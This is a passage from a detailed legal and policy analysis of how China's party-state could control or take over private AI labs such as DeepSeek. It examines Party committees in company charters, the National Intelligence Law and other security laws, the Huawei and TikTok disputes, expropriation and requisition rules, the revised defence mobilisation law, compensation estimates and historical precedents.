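Private firms were more likely to amend their charters if a director or chief executive had previously held a government or Party post of at least middling rank. This connection raised the probability by nearly three percentage points, an increase equal to about half the average rate. It had only a weak effect on which clauses a firm chose. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that many private firms were signalling loyalty without giving the Party a lasting role in their decisions.

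Shareholders could sometimes resist. In January 2017 a state-controlled property developer in Tianjin failed to win the two-thirds vote that a charter change requires. Officials then suspended such votes at companies where the state held less than two-thirds of the shares, and the developer's amendment passed almost unanimously that May. State firms that were also listed in Hong Kong or abroad adopted about one fewer clause on average, and the clauses they left out were mostly about appointments. *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) studies Hong Kong-listed Chinese firms and argues that the market's response to such interference depends on how a company's stakeholders interact.

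The 5.9% figure is probably out of date. On 30 September 2018, three months before the data end, China's securities regulator issued a new governance code. It requires listed companies to establish party organisations, according to the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis. Only state-controlled companies have to write party building into their charters, but the writer Douglas Lucas, citing later work by Lin, describes a surge of private firms that did the same. The study also offers little direct evidence about the leading AI developers, since Alibaba and Tencent are listed outside the mainland and ByteDance and DeepSeek were not listed at all. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, the code will apply to it.

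It is much harder to establish whether party organisations change what companies do. Large, well-connected firms are more likely to have active party organisations, so simply comparing firms with and without them cannot separate the committee's influence from the effects of size and connections. Charters do not record what happened in meetings, and companies seldom disclose which executives hold Party posts. Lin and Milhaupt asked for disclosure of this information about executives in a comment to the American securities regulator.

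Some foreign executives described interference in 2017. Lucas collects reports of political pressure over operations, investment and access to technology, which companies sometimes resisted. One European executive worried that once the Party was part of a company's governance, "they have direct rights". Much of that pressure fell on joint ventures with state-owned partners, where the partner could use its shares to back the committee's demands. A Party branch in a founder-controlled lab lacks that support.

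### The 2020 opinion and the 2025 law

In September 2020 the Party's central office published an opinion on "united front" work in the private economy. The united front is the Party's effort to win over influential people outside its own ranks. Like a Politburo statement, the opinion contains instructions for officials but is not law. It is mainly about individuals, including major investors, the people who control private firms and managers who own shares. Officials are to strengthen these people's political education, consult them on policy and develop a core group the Party can rely on at critical moments. That same week, Xi told officials to unite private businesspeople around the Party.

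Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the official business federation, proposed giving party organisations in private firms control over personnel decisions and the power to audit the company. His proposal suggests that they did not already have these powers.

The Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May 2025 (China Information News, 2026), includes guarantees for property. It also places work on the private economy under the Party's leadership and requires private companies and those who run them to support that leadership. The law refers to the Party's own rules on party organisations inside private companies and gives these organisations a role of "political guidance". The legislature kept the leading role for party organisations in state firms.

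A prosecutor or regulator might still invoke the duty to support Party leadership against a founder who openly defied Beijing. But the duty does not specify what a founder must do or which official may demand it, so it would be an odd basis for ordering someone to sell a company.

### Command, information or loyalty

Many American lawmakers see the Party's presence as a chain of command. In a report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to Huawei's equipment and warns of technology "developed under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party". Party discipline partly supports this view. The Party's constitution requires members to carry out Party decisions and accept any job the Party assigns them, so a founder who is a member, such as Alibaba's Jack Ma, could be expelled for refusing an order.

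Expelling a founder from the Party would not transfer any of the founder's shares, and a founder who is not a member cannot be expelled. The committee is also poorly placed to threaten the founder, because its secretary may be an executive whom the founder hired and can dismiss. Even the strongest consultation clauses in private companies' charters leave the final decision to the board or the managers. A higher Party body could deliver a demand through the committee, but an official could deliver the same demand by phone. In either case, the founder would be responding to the regulators, police and prosecutors behind that body.

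A committee may be more useful as a source of information. Its members work in the company, know its staff and report to a Party body outside it. StepFun's committee passed on complaints about parking, and a committee could plausibly also report that a founder was planning to move researchers abroad, though there is no good public evidence that one at an AI lab has passed on anything so sensitive. Such information would help officials decide when to step in and whom to approach, but they would still need another power to make the founder hand over the company.

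At least for private firms, the charter data best fit a third explanation, that a committee lets a company show loyalty while giving up little. Lin and Milhaupt still warn against dismissing the whole campaign as empty rhetoric. If the clauses meant nothing, state firms would have had no reason to leave some out or negotiate over the wording. A public show of loyalty might make it more embarrassing for a private founder to refuse the party later, but it falls well short of a promise to give up the business.

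In a handover, a committee would probably have more influence over the staff than over the founder. It could identify which engineers are Party members, explain the move to them and press them to join the joint project. As members, each of them would have a personal duty to accept assignments. But the Party constitution also allows members to leave the Party, so an engineer who did not want to move could avoid the duty by doing so.

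## Duties to help the intelligence services, and the dispute over what they compel

Several security laws allow the police and the intelligence services to demand help from any company in China, so officials can find out what an AI lab is doing without depending on its Party branch. Foreign governments most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which many politicians read as proof that no Chinese company can refuse the state anything. Legal scholars disagree about whether the wording goes that far, and some think the wording makes little difference.

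### What the National Intelligence Law requires

*Kinas underrättelselag*, a Swedish briefing (Carlsson, 2025), describes the National Intelligence Law as China's first public statute on its intelligence services. The law covers the intelligence arms of the state security authorities, the police and the military. The legislature amended it in 2018, and JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, still listed that version as the latest in March 2026.

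Article 7, the law's best-known provision, requires in the Chinese text that all organisations and citizens support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and keep secret what they learn about it. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations.

Article 7 does not specify who may ask for what. The practical powers come later:

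- Article 14 lets the agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary" help with lawful intelligence work.
- Article 16 lets officers who have approval and show their credentials enter restricted places, question people, and read or take relevant files, materials and objects.
- Article 17 gives officers priority use of vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, or lets them requisition these things. They must return them when the task is over, pay the costs and compensate for any damage.
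- Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work. They can face discipline at their workplace, a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

Article 28 sets no fine and does not define "obstruct". Tanner (2017) pointed out the missing definition in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* soon after the law passed. A company that declines to help breaches its duty under Article 7, but it cannot tell from the text whether declining also counts as obstruction.

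A company that thinks an officer has gone too far can complain under Article 27. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report the result, and nobody may retaliate. Officers who abuse their powers or leak trade secrets face discipline or prosecution. But the law does not specify the authority, and Tanner suspected that companies might only be able to complain to the intelligence agencies themselves. The law also provides no way to suspend a demand during the investigation. American companies, by contrast, have often gone to federal court to challenge their own security agencies' demands for information.

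### Similar duties in other security laws

If Beijing repealed the National Intelligence Law tomorrow, a lab would still have to help the security services under at least three other statutes.

| Law | What a company must do | Stated penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Support counter-espionage work, hand over evidence truthfully and let officers inspect its devices and collect data | For refusing data collection, the penalties in the Data Security Law |
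| Data Security Law (2021) | Cooperate when the police or state security collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes | CNY 50,000 to 500,000 for the company, and CNY 10,000 to 100,000 for the managers responsible |
| Cybersecurity Law (amended version in force since January 2026) | Give the police and state security technical support and assistance | In the original version, the same fines as in the Data Security Law |

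The Cybersecurity Law places its duty on "network operators". *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defines these as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. That includes every AI lab. The latest amendments added an article on AI that provides for state support for research, training data and computing power, along with closer monitoring of risks, but gives officials no new way to take control of a lab.

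The maximum fine is CNY 500,000 (about 74,000 dollars), which is very small for a company like DeepSeek. A company that obeys a state security request is evidently worried about something else, such as the detention of its managers or trouble with other regulators.

One published case gives some idea of how the agencies treat a company they consider a risk. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide for foreign companies by a large Beijing law firm, describes a public operation against Capvision, a consulting firm that connected clients with industry experts. State security officers in Suzhou suspected that its experts had passed on secrets about defence, finance and advanced technology, and ordered Capvision to correct its practices. The guide mentions no change of ownership or management, even though officials presented the case as a threat to national security.

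### The opinion filed for Huawei

Much of the legal debate began with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2018 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering whether to bar American carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it judged a security threat. Huawei filed an opinion by two Zhong Lun lawyers, who argued that no Chinese law authorised the government to make an equipment maker plant spyware or back doors in its products.

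The lawyers' best argument is that the law's text limits the duty to help. Article 7 requires help only "in accordance with law", Article 8 protects companies' lawful rights, and Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers. On this reading, an order to install a back door is unlawful if no statute authorises it, and a company has no duty to obey. The lawyers also argued that the law did not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China.

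Critics questioned whether Zhong Lun's opinion was independent. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* noted that the firm's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Huawei had hired the London law firm Clifford Chance to review the opinion. The Financial Times' *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* quoted the review as finding "a sound analysis", but Clifford Chance stated that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. None of this shows that Zhong Lun misread the statutes, and Jacques deLisle, an American scholar of Chinese law, submitted a statement that largely supported Huawei's position.

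Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, made the related argument in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying, because intelligence work under the law has to be defensive. Article 11 partly supports this reading, since it directs the agencies to gather intelligence on acts that harm China's security or interests when foreigners commit or sponsor them, or when Chinese people commit them together with foreigners. But Article 2 gives intelligence work much broader aims, including informing major national decisions and protecting economic development, and Article 10 lets the agencies work abroad. Those two articles are hard to read as limiting the agencies to catching spies.

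Tanner, an American specialist on Chinese policing, saw the National Intelligence Law as a move from defence to offence. The 2014 version of the Counter-Espionage Law mainly required people to help stop foreign spies. The newer law requires them to help Chinese agencies with their own intelligence work, without defining "intelligence". Tanner acknowledged that most of the powers to enter, search and question were not new, so the change lay in the duty to help. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019), a reply to Gu, treated the duty's political history in China, which it called bloody, as the greater concern.

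The drafting history can support either side. A May 2017 draft expressly listed companies among those required to help, but the final text mentions only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner thought the drafters had been forced to soften the law, while Carlsson thinks they deliberately chose a word broad enough to cover every kind of organisation. The difference hardly matters for an AI lab, because a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense of the word.

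### Whether the wording matters

Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University, answered Huawei's lawyers at the firm Zhong Lun in *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019). He mainly objected that limits in a statute offer little protection unless courts will enforce them against the government. Zhong Lun had examined what officials may lawfully order, but Huawei's customers wanted to know whether the company could refuse an unlawful order. To do that, it would need judges willing to rule against the security services. The Party leads both the courts and those services, so a company would be unlikely to win.

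Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who founded the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that foreigners read far too much into Article 7. He doubts that its drafters meant to make people gather or share information for the state. Article 7 carries no penalty of its own, and the phrase "in accordance with law" may make the duty subject to other statutes that protect companies and individuals, such as the personal data law. Daum also considers the question less important than foreigners think, because China can spy without Article 7 and a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services whatever the law said.

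Clarke and Daum disagree about how to read the law but largely agree about where the state's power comes from. Carlsson similarly writes that refusing is difficult because of power relations and custom, not because of any statute. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, an analysis published by Canada's intelligence service, also describes the law as mostly writing down what the agencies already did. The agencies had long compelled citizens to cooperate and commandeered vehicles and lodgings.

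Good evidence for this view predates the law. In 2012, five years before the legislature passed Article 7, an American congressional committee investigated Huawei and its competitor ZTE. It concluded that Chinese law would apparently oblige both companies to cooperate with any government request to use their systems. It did not conclude that either company had breached American security.

Zhong Lun's reading of the text is therefore defensible, but a founder would be unwise to rely on it. The law's written approval procedures and penalties for abuse may still restrain a junior officer or a local office, but they would hardly restrain the top leadership.

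### How foreign governments have used the law

Foreign politicians usually give the law its broadest reading. In a Canadian parliamentary hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca, a committee member said it compels all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to collaborate with state agents on request. The member quoted Article 7 as requiring cooperation with intelligence "agencies", although the Chinese text refers to intelligence "work". The Cipher Brief's opinion article *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) went further, claiming that the law compels Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world, although nothing in Article 7 orders anyone to steal. American counterintelligence officials were more careful, warning in an NCSC bulletin (2023) that China's security laws "may" compel Chinese employees of American firms in China to help its intelligence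 services.

Regulators have based decisions on the view that Chinese law obliges firms to cooperate with the intelligence services. In August 2018 Australia warned its phone companies against using 5G suppliers likely to be subject to foreign government directions that conflicted with Australian law. In June 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission formally designated Huawei and ZTE as national security threats, partly because of this legal obligation. Neither government needed to show that Huawei had received an order to cooperate.

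Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, finds this reasoning in several countries and calls it a demand for "immunity from foreign jurisdiction". A government that makes this demand wants its companies' data out of reach of any foreign state that could order someone to hand it over, even if a foreign provider promises to resist. France's standard for secure cloud services, for example, bars any single owner from outside the European Union from holding more than 24% of the provider. The European Union's highest court used similar reasoning in 2020, when it struck down a data transfer agreement with the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. China's Data Security Law likewise forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

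The most important case of this kind is *TikTok v. Garland*. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users argued that the law violated their right to free speech, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025.

The court based its decision on the risk that China could obtain data on TikTok's roughly 170 million American users. It took its description of Chinese law from a House committee report, which stated that ByteDance had to assist with intelligence work and ensure that the Chinese government had access to the private data it held. The judges did not examine the articles of the National Intelligence Law or decide between Zhong Lun's reading and Clarke's, so their ruling is weak evidence of what Chinese law means. It does show how much weight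 an American court will give to fears about that law.

There was little public evidence of actual compulsion. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to force it to turn over user data because China had better ways to gather intelligence. The Supreme Court answered that even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get Americans' data, Congress could reasonably infer that it might. The government had also described China's long effort to collect large datasets on Americans. It had filed classified evidence, but the court did not rely on it.

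In the lower court, the U.S. government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. But a senior intelligence official stated that ByteDance and TikTok had acted on Chinese demands to censor content outside China. This is evidence that the company complied with the state, but it concerns censorship and does not show which law, if any, officials invoked.

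Judges in such a case decide how much risk their own government may guard against, so they can uphold a precaution without finding that the danger has ever materialised. Chander, who led two briefs by legal scholars opposing the TikTok law, thinks the drawbacks of such measures are too great and that they do little to stop foreign surveillance, since a government can also hack or buy the data it wants. This policy argument is compatible with the court's view that ByteDance could be pressured in China.

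### What these duties could extract from an AI lab

If state security officers arrived at DeepSeek's Hangzhou office with the right approvals, Article 16 would let them enter its restricted areas, question its engineers and copy relevant files. An unreleased model's weights would probably count as relevant material if the officers could connect them to an intelligence task. The officers could also ask engineers to explain the code or help run the model. They could temporarily use the building and perhaps its computers, although Article 17 does not mention computers. The wider power to requisition property in emergencies and war comes from other laws.

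After the officers left, Liang Wenfeng would still own his shares, appoint the managers and decide what to train next. None of the four laws has a procedure for changing this. A law that forces the transfer of a company would normally have to specify who can order it, who receives the shares and how much the owner is paid. The National Intelligence Law compensates people for property they lose while helping the agencies, but it has no article on valuing a company or replacing its board.

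An official might try to stretch the duty to help to cover a whole research programme. Article 14 sets no limit on how long the help can last, and Article 2 is broad enough to include technology that matters to the economy. The agencies could plausibly ask a lab to build a model for their own use. They would find it harder to present a civilian project shared with the United States as Chinese intelligence work. Article 13 allows them to cooperate with foreign partners, but Article 19 forbids them to leak trade secrets, which include a lab's unreleased weights and training methods.

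The security services would be more useful to Beijing as a source of pressure. A founder who had spent a week in detention for obstruction under the intelligence law might agree to sell, and the sale would then take place under ordinary company law, with the founder's signature on the contract. There is no public evidence that officials have used the intelligence law this way against an AI lab.

The duty to help would also make foreign partners suspicious after a handover. Carlsson reads the law as covering Chinese citizens abroad and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but Zhong Lun disputes this reading. An engineer with parents in Hangzhou might find it hard to refuse a request, wherever the project was based and whatever passport they held. The United States would not let ByteDance keep the data of short-video users, and it would surely worry more about giving Chinese engineers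 access to the weights of the world's most capable model.

Chinese engineers would have their own reasons to be careful, because the security laws are much better suited to keeping information in China than to sending it abroad. In 2023 the legislature widened the definition of espionage from illegally supplying foreigners with state secrets and intelligence to include supplying other documents, data and items that concern national security. Zhong Lun's guide describes how broadly officials can apply such rules. The former head of an agricultural company, a Mr Zhu, sold five types of parent rice seed to a foreign buyer. Secrecy officials classified the seeds as intelligence, and in January 2024 a court in Hefei sentenced Zhu to 18 months in prison. Officials could classify training code the same way, so Chinese engineers would want written permission from Beijing before telling their foreign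 colleagues anything important.

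## Expropriation, requisition and compensation

The intelligence law lets officers copy a lab's files and borrow its building, but it does not let the party-state take ownership of the lab. China's constitution allows the state to expropriate and requisition property. Expropriation (*zhengshou*) is the permanent taking of property for the public interest, with compensation. Requisition (*zhengyong*) is compulsory temporary use, normally in an emergency, after which the state returns the property. Detailed rules exist for taking land and buildings, but no general statute sets out how to take a company.

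### What the texts cover

Under Article 13 of the constitution, citizens' lawful private property is inviolable, but the state may expropriate or requisition it under certain conditions (NPC Observer, *Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The legislature added this wording in 2004. Article 12 uses slightly stronger wording for public property, calling it "sacred and inviolable".

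The *Civil Code of China* (National People's Congress, 2020) contains the general rules on taking property. The *Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2019) and the *Regulation on the Implementation of the Foreign Investment Law* (State Council, 2019) contain further promises to foreign investors.

| Provision | What the state may take | Conditions | Compensation |
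|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 13 | Private property | Public interest; in accordance with law | Required, with no standard |
| Civil Code, Article 117 | Immovable and movable property | Public interest; powers and procedures laid down by law | Fair and reasonable |
| Civil Code, Article 243 | Collectively owned land, buildings and other immovable property | Same as Article 117 | Listed payments for land, resettlement and housing |
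| Civil Code, Article 245 | Temporary use of immovable and movable property | Emergencies such as disaster relief and epidemic control | Return after use, plus compensation |
| Foreign Investment Law, Article 20 | Foreign investors' investments | Special circumstances; public interest; statutory procedures | Fair, reasonable and timely |
| Implementing regulation, Article 21 | Foreign investors' investments | No discrimination; legal procedures | Timely, at market value |

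Article 11 of the Legislation Law reserves expropriation and requisition to the national legislature, so only a statute can authorise them.

### The missing procedure

A 2011 State Council regulation sets out the steps a city must follow to demolish a block of flats for a project such as a railway. The city must show that the project serves a public interest listed in the regulation, assess the risk of unrest, and publish its compensation plan for at least 30 days of comment. The owners choose an appraiser. The city must pay at least the market price of similar property on the day it announces the expropriation, and it must pay before anyone moves out. If an owner still refuses to leave, the city must ask a court to enforce the decision.

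No such regulation exists for expropriating a company like DeepSeek. Article 243 of the Civil Code covers only land, buildings and other immovable property, as did Article 42 of the Property Law, which the Code replaced. Article 117 also covers movable property, which would include DeepSeek's servers, but it leaves the powers and procedures to other laws. Shares, trade secrets and data are neither immovable nor movable property. The Code recognises them in separate articles, and Article 117 doesn't mention them.

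A government lawyer could reasonably argue that "private property" in the constitution includes shares, but it would still be unclear who may sign an expropriation order, who receives the shares and how the state values them. The Foreign Investment Law leaves a similar gap. It requires any expropriation to follow statutory procedures, but no such procedures exist for companies. Regulators can take over failing banks and insurers under special laws, but these do not apply to a healthy technology company.

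If the legislature wrote an expropriation procedure, shares would be the easiest to take. The company would still own its weights, code and contracts, and the new shareholder would control the company. Taking the weights alone would be more complicated, because officials would have to specify which copies they were taking and whether the lab could keep one.

Labs with foreign investors have some extra protection on paper. Article 22 of the Foreign Investment Law bans officials from using administrative means to force technology transfers, and Article 24 of the law's implementing regulation extends this to disguised pressure through licences, inspections and penalties. The ban covers companies that are only partly foreign-owned.

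Patent law allows a narrower kind of taking. Under Article 54 of the Patent Law, the patent office can license an invention to others without the owner's consent in a national emergency or for the public interest. The user pays a reasonable fee and cannot pass the licence on. China is not known to have granted such a licence. One would do little for a joint project, since most compulsory licences must mainly serve the Chinese market. Patents are also already public, and a compulsory licence cannot force a lab to reveal its most valuable methods, which are usually trade secrets.

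### How fast the legislature could act

The legislature could fill this gap quickly. The Hong Kong security law took about a month, and even ordinary bills can move fast. The Foreign Investment Law passed in March 2019, less than three months after its first reading, during trade negotiations with the United States. Legislators first discussed the revised National Defense Mobilization Law on 27 April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Draft revision to China's National Defense Mobilization Law submitted for first reading* (2026), and passed it four months later, on 28 August, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

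Bills normally go through three readings. NPC Observer's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* notes that the 2023 amendments to that law authorised emergency lawmaking, so the Standing Committee can now pass an urgent bill after one reading.

Article 12 of the Legislation Law offers an even shorter route. It lets the legislature authorise the State Council, China's cabinet, to regulate some matters reserved for legislation before a law is passed, normally for up to five years. The exclusions include criminal penalties and limits on personal freedom, but not expropriation. A one-page decision could therefore let the State Council write the rules for taking AI labs. The legislature did something similar in August 2007, when it left the rules for expropriating urban homes to the State Council, which did not finish them until January 2011.

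The legislature can also suspend inconvenient provisions. It did so with parts of the mobilisation law in October 2021, while the Party reorganised the system, as Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, recalls in 中国国防报's *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (2026).

A public bill would warn the labs. DeepSeek could publish its unreleased weights within hours, and researchers could leave the country unless officials had already stopped them. Beijing would probably want control of the weights and the researchers before it published a draft.

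### Requisition and defence mobilisation

Chinese officials have much more recent experience with requisition. In February 2020 the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, requisitioned face masks on their way to Chongqing, which had far more Covid-19 cases. The province ordered Dali to return them, and city officials lost their posts or received other punishments. Local governments' power to requisition evidently has limits, even in an emergency.

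The National Defense Mobilization Law, whose revised version took effect on 1 October 2026, is the most important requisition law for an AI lab. 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026) gives the text. Under Article 13, the legislature's Standing Committee decides on general or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, Article 14 lets the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, take the necessary measures while reporting to the Standing Committee.

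The broad grounds for mobilisation include threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and "development interests". The opening article of the 2010 version, in JETRO's Japanese translation, does not mention development interests. According to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks the revised wording could let Beijing use the law short of war. A leadership that feared an American lead in superintelligence could plausibly call that lead a threat to China's development interests.

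OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research institute, argues that the revision of China's defence mobilisation law greatly increases the ability to mobilise resources quickly, including technological and digital ones, but does not revolutionise the mobilisation system. The Standing Committee still formally makes the decision to mobilise, but in the analysis's view the revision in effect takes that decision away from state bodies and gives it to the Party and Xi Jinping.

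The chapter on civilian resources used to cover only requisition, and now covers expropriation too. The National Defence Law already mentioned expropriation before this revision, and the new power has conditions. At a public talk reported in 扬子晚报's *国防动员人人有责* (2026), a district mobilisation office in Nanjing explained that governments may take civilian resources only after mobilisation has begun, and only if official stockpiles fall short. Yang Tai-yuan, who heads a Taiwanese security firm, therefore overstates the change when he tells Radio Taiwan International that it amounts to a blank cheque for taking any company operating in China.

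The 2010 law defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organisations and individuals use for production, services or daily life. The Nanjing office gives vehicles, sites and equipment as examples, and lists homes, household necessities and the supplies of care homes as exempt. A data centre easily fits this description. Model weights may not, because the Chinese word for "materials" usually means physical goods, and company shares fit even less well.

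Officials must issue receipts for requisitioned property, return it promptly after use and undo any modifications. They must also pay fair and reasonable compensation for destroyed property and direct economic losses. These rules work well for a physical object such as a lorry, but less well for model weights. If the state requisitioned a disk of weights, the lab would get the disk back but could not know whether someone had kept a copy. Profits lost because the model was no longer secret might not count as a direct loss.

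The revised law mentions software elsewhere, in its chapter on military research and production. Article 47 requires companies with mobilisation tasks in this field to stockpile the technology, data and software they need and to build teams of specialists. Once mobilisation begins, Article 49 requires these companies' suppliers of technology, data or software to put military needs first. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* concluded from similar articles in the draft that Chinese law treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilise. This is persuasive about use, since the army could get priority access to a model, but neither article gives the army ownership.

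Several provisions cover skilled staff. Ministries can arrange for other organisations to lend technology and people to military producers. Local governments can assign eligible citizens to defence service, which under the 2010 law meant supporting the armed forces, providing war relief and helping to keep order. The army can also call up engineers on its reserve rolls, and Article 37 bars those marked for call-up from leaving their registered area without permission.

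These powers would suit a national AI programme much better than a joint project with the United States. Article 2 defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength. Beijing could use the law to put private firms' chips and engineers to work for the army, but sharing them with the United States would be very hard to fit under that definition. Even at home, officials may not be able to mobilise as much as the law allows. China has about 70% of the world's drone production capacity, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology, cited by Domino Theory, estimated that its drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs. The main difficulty was mobilising civilian firms.

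### What DeepSeek would cost

If China passed the missing statute and promised to pay market value, the obvious starting point for DeepSeek would be CNY 615.5 billion, the reported valuation from its second funding round.

| What the state buys | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 100% × 615.5 billion | CNY 615.5 billion |
| Liang Wenfeng's own shares | 67.42% × 615.5 billion | CNY 415 billion |
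| The whole company, at 5% annual interest | 5% × 615.5 billion | CNY 30.8 billion a year |

Liang's shares alone would be enough to change the charter or approve a merger, so the state would not need to buy out anyone else. The full price is more than ten times the capital of the national AI fund, but about a third of China's 2025 central defence budget of CNY 1.78 trillion. Beijing could afford it, and could spread the cost by paying in bonds.

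Agreeing on the price would be harder than finding the money. Investors paid the November price for small stakes without votes, so a buyer of the whole company might owe a premium. But much of DeepSeek's value depends on Liang and on researchers who might leave. The valuation date matters too, because the company's value would probably fall once Beijing announced the takeover.

If the state took only a copy of the weights, DeepSeek would still have its models and staff, so the state would be paying for the loss of exclusive use. If an appraiser decided that sharing its unreleased models cut the company's value by 20%, compensation would be CNY 123 billion. But appraisers have no established way to choose that percentage, especially for a company that gives many of its models away.

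Chinese owners also lack a clear right to compensation at market value. The regulation that provides for this applies to foreign investors, while Liang would have to rely on the Civil Code's "fair and reasonable" compensation. Liang's lawyers could make a good argument from Article 113 of the Code, which in China Daily's English text protects everyone's property rights equally, but they would need a sympathetic judge.

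### Where an owner could turn

An owner who objects to an expropriation, or to the amount of compensation, can ask the government to reconsider or can sue under the Administrative Litigation Law. The foreign investment regulation gives foreigners the same two options. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the decision, so the owner could lose the company long before the judgment.

The courts may not accept the case, because Article 13 of the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs. A mobilisation order would almost certainly count as an act of state, and the transfer of a lab to carry out a treaty with the United States might too.

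Foreign investors may also have a remedy under China's bilateral investment treaties, of which there are about a hundred. In these treaties, each country promises to compensate the other's investors for expropriation. Many of the early ones allow international arbitration only over the amount of compensation, while some later ones, such as the 2003 treaty with Germany, allow it for investment disputes more generally. The United States has no such treaty with China, and a Chinese founder cannot bring a treaty claim against China. Investors who hold contracts with a Chinese company instead of its shares would first have to show that they have a protected investment.

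Few foreign investors have brought treaty claims against China. Ansung Housing, a South Korean developer, filed one in 2014 over a golf and housing project in Jiangsu province. It alleged that local officials had withheld land they had promised, and that it had to sell the project at a loss. In March 2017 a tribunal at the World Bank's arbitration centre dismissed the claim because Ansung had missed the treaty's three-year deadline, without ruling on the officials' conduct.

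A government can also take control of a company without formally expropriating it. In 2023, Moscow placed the Russian subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg under "temporary management", as Kwiatkowski notes in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*. Kwiatkowski advises foreign companies in China to reduce their exposure before any mobilisation order, because it would be too late afterwards.

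### The buyout of the 1950s

The Communist Party has taken over nearly all of China's private industry once before, without a general expropriation law. From 1954 it converted the larger private companies into joint state-private enterprises. In January 1956 this became a mass campaign, and Beijing's private businesses converted within about two weeks. Formally, the owners applied to join, but by then the state controlled their raw materials, orders and credit, and they had seen in a harsh 1952 campaign against businesspeople how resistance could be punished.

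Officials often valued the owners' assets at less than they were worth, and the state paid 5% interest on that value each year whether or not the business made a profit. The private shares came to about CNY 2.4 billion, so the interest cost roughly CNY 120 million a year. Many owners stayed on as salaried managers because the state needed their skills. The government promised to pay the interest for seven years, extended the term, and then stopped paying in September 1966, early in the Cultural Revolution.

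An owner paid from the start of 1956 would have received about 53% of the assessed value in total, but would never have got the capital back. If Beijing bought DeepSeek on these terms and paid for the same period, almost eleven years, the owners would receive about CNY 328 billion.

The constitution's preamble still records the "socialist transformation" of private ownership as complete, but Article 11 now calls the private sector an important part of the market economy. A second nationwide buyout is hard to imagine. The state could more easily repeat the method at one company, by making independence so difficult that the owner applied to give it up.

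### The oil wells of northern Shaanxi

In the 1990s, local governments in the poor north of Shaanxi province invited private investors to drill for oil, and the investors drilled thousands of wells. Central government ministries ordered an end to the practice in 1999. In 2003, local governments took over the wells with police support and put them under state-run oil companies. Officials set the compensation, which the owners considered a small fraction of what the wells were worth.

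The governments described the seizures as taking back rights that private investors should never have had. Article 9 of the constitution makes mineral resources state property, and only companies with a national licence could legally produce oil. The seizures also came a year before the constitution promised compensation for expropriated private property.

The owners hired a Beijing lawyer, Zhu Jiuhu, to sue the authorities, but the legal challenge did not win back the wells. Police detained Zhu in May 2005 and held him for about four months. In January 2006 a local court sentenced Feng Bingxian, one of the investors' leaders, to three years in prison for gathering a crowd to disturb public order.

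DeepSeek's owners have a much clearer title to their shares than the investors had to the oil. But Article 13 protects only "lawful" property, so officials who wanted to take over a lab cheaply could look for something unlawful in how it obtained its data, chips or money.

### What the 2025 law adds

The Private Economy Promotion Law responds partly to abuses by local officials. When they expropriate or requisition a private company's property, they must strictly follow the limits and procedures set by law and pay fair and reasonable compensation. When they freeze assets in an investigation, they must separate the company's property from the founder's. The law also bars them from using administrative or criminal powers to interfere in business disputes.

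These rules would have given the Shaanxi investors better arguments against their local governments, but they would protect Liang much less against the central leadership. The law repeats the Civil Code's compensation standard without guaranteeing market value, and it creates neither a procedure for taking a company nor an independent body to judge the result. The legislature that passed it could also write an exception for AI labs.

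The law's political purpose may protect founders better than its wording does. Beijing passed it to restore confidence among private businesspeople after years of penalties against technology companies, and seizing DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, would destroy much of that confidence. If China's leaders wanted the company, they would therefore have good reason to press Liang to sell it.

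## How regulators took over Anbang, Baoshang Bank and HNA

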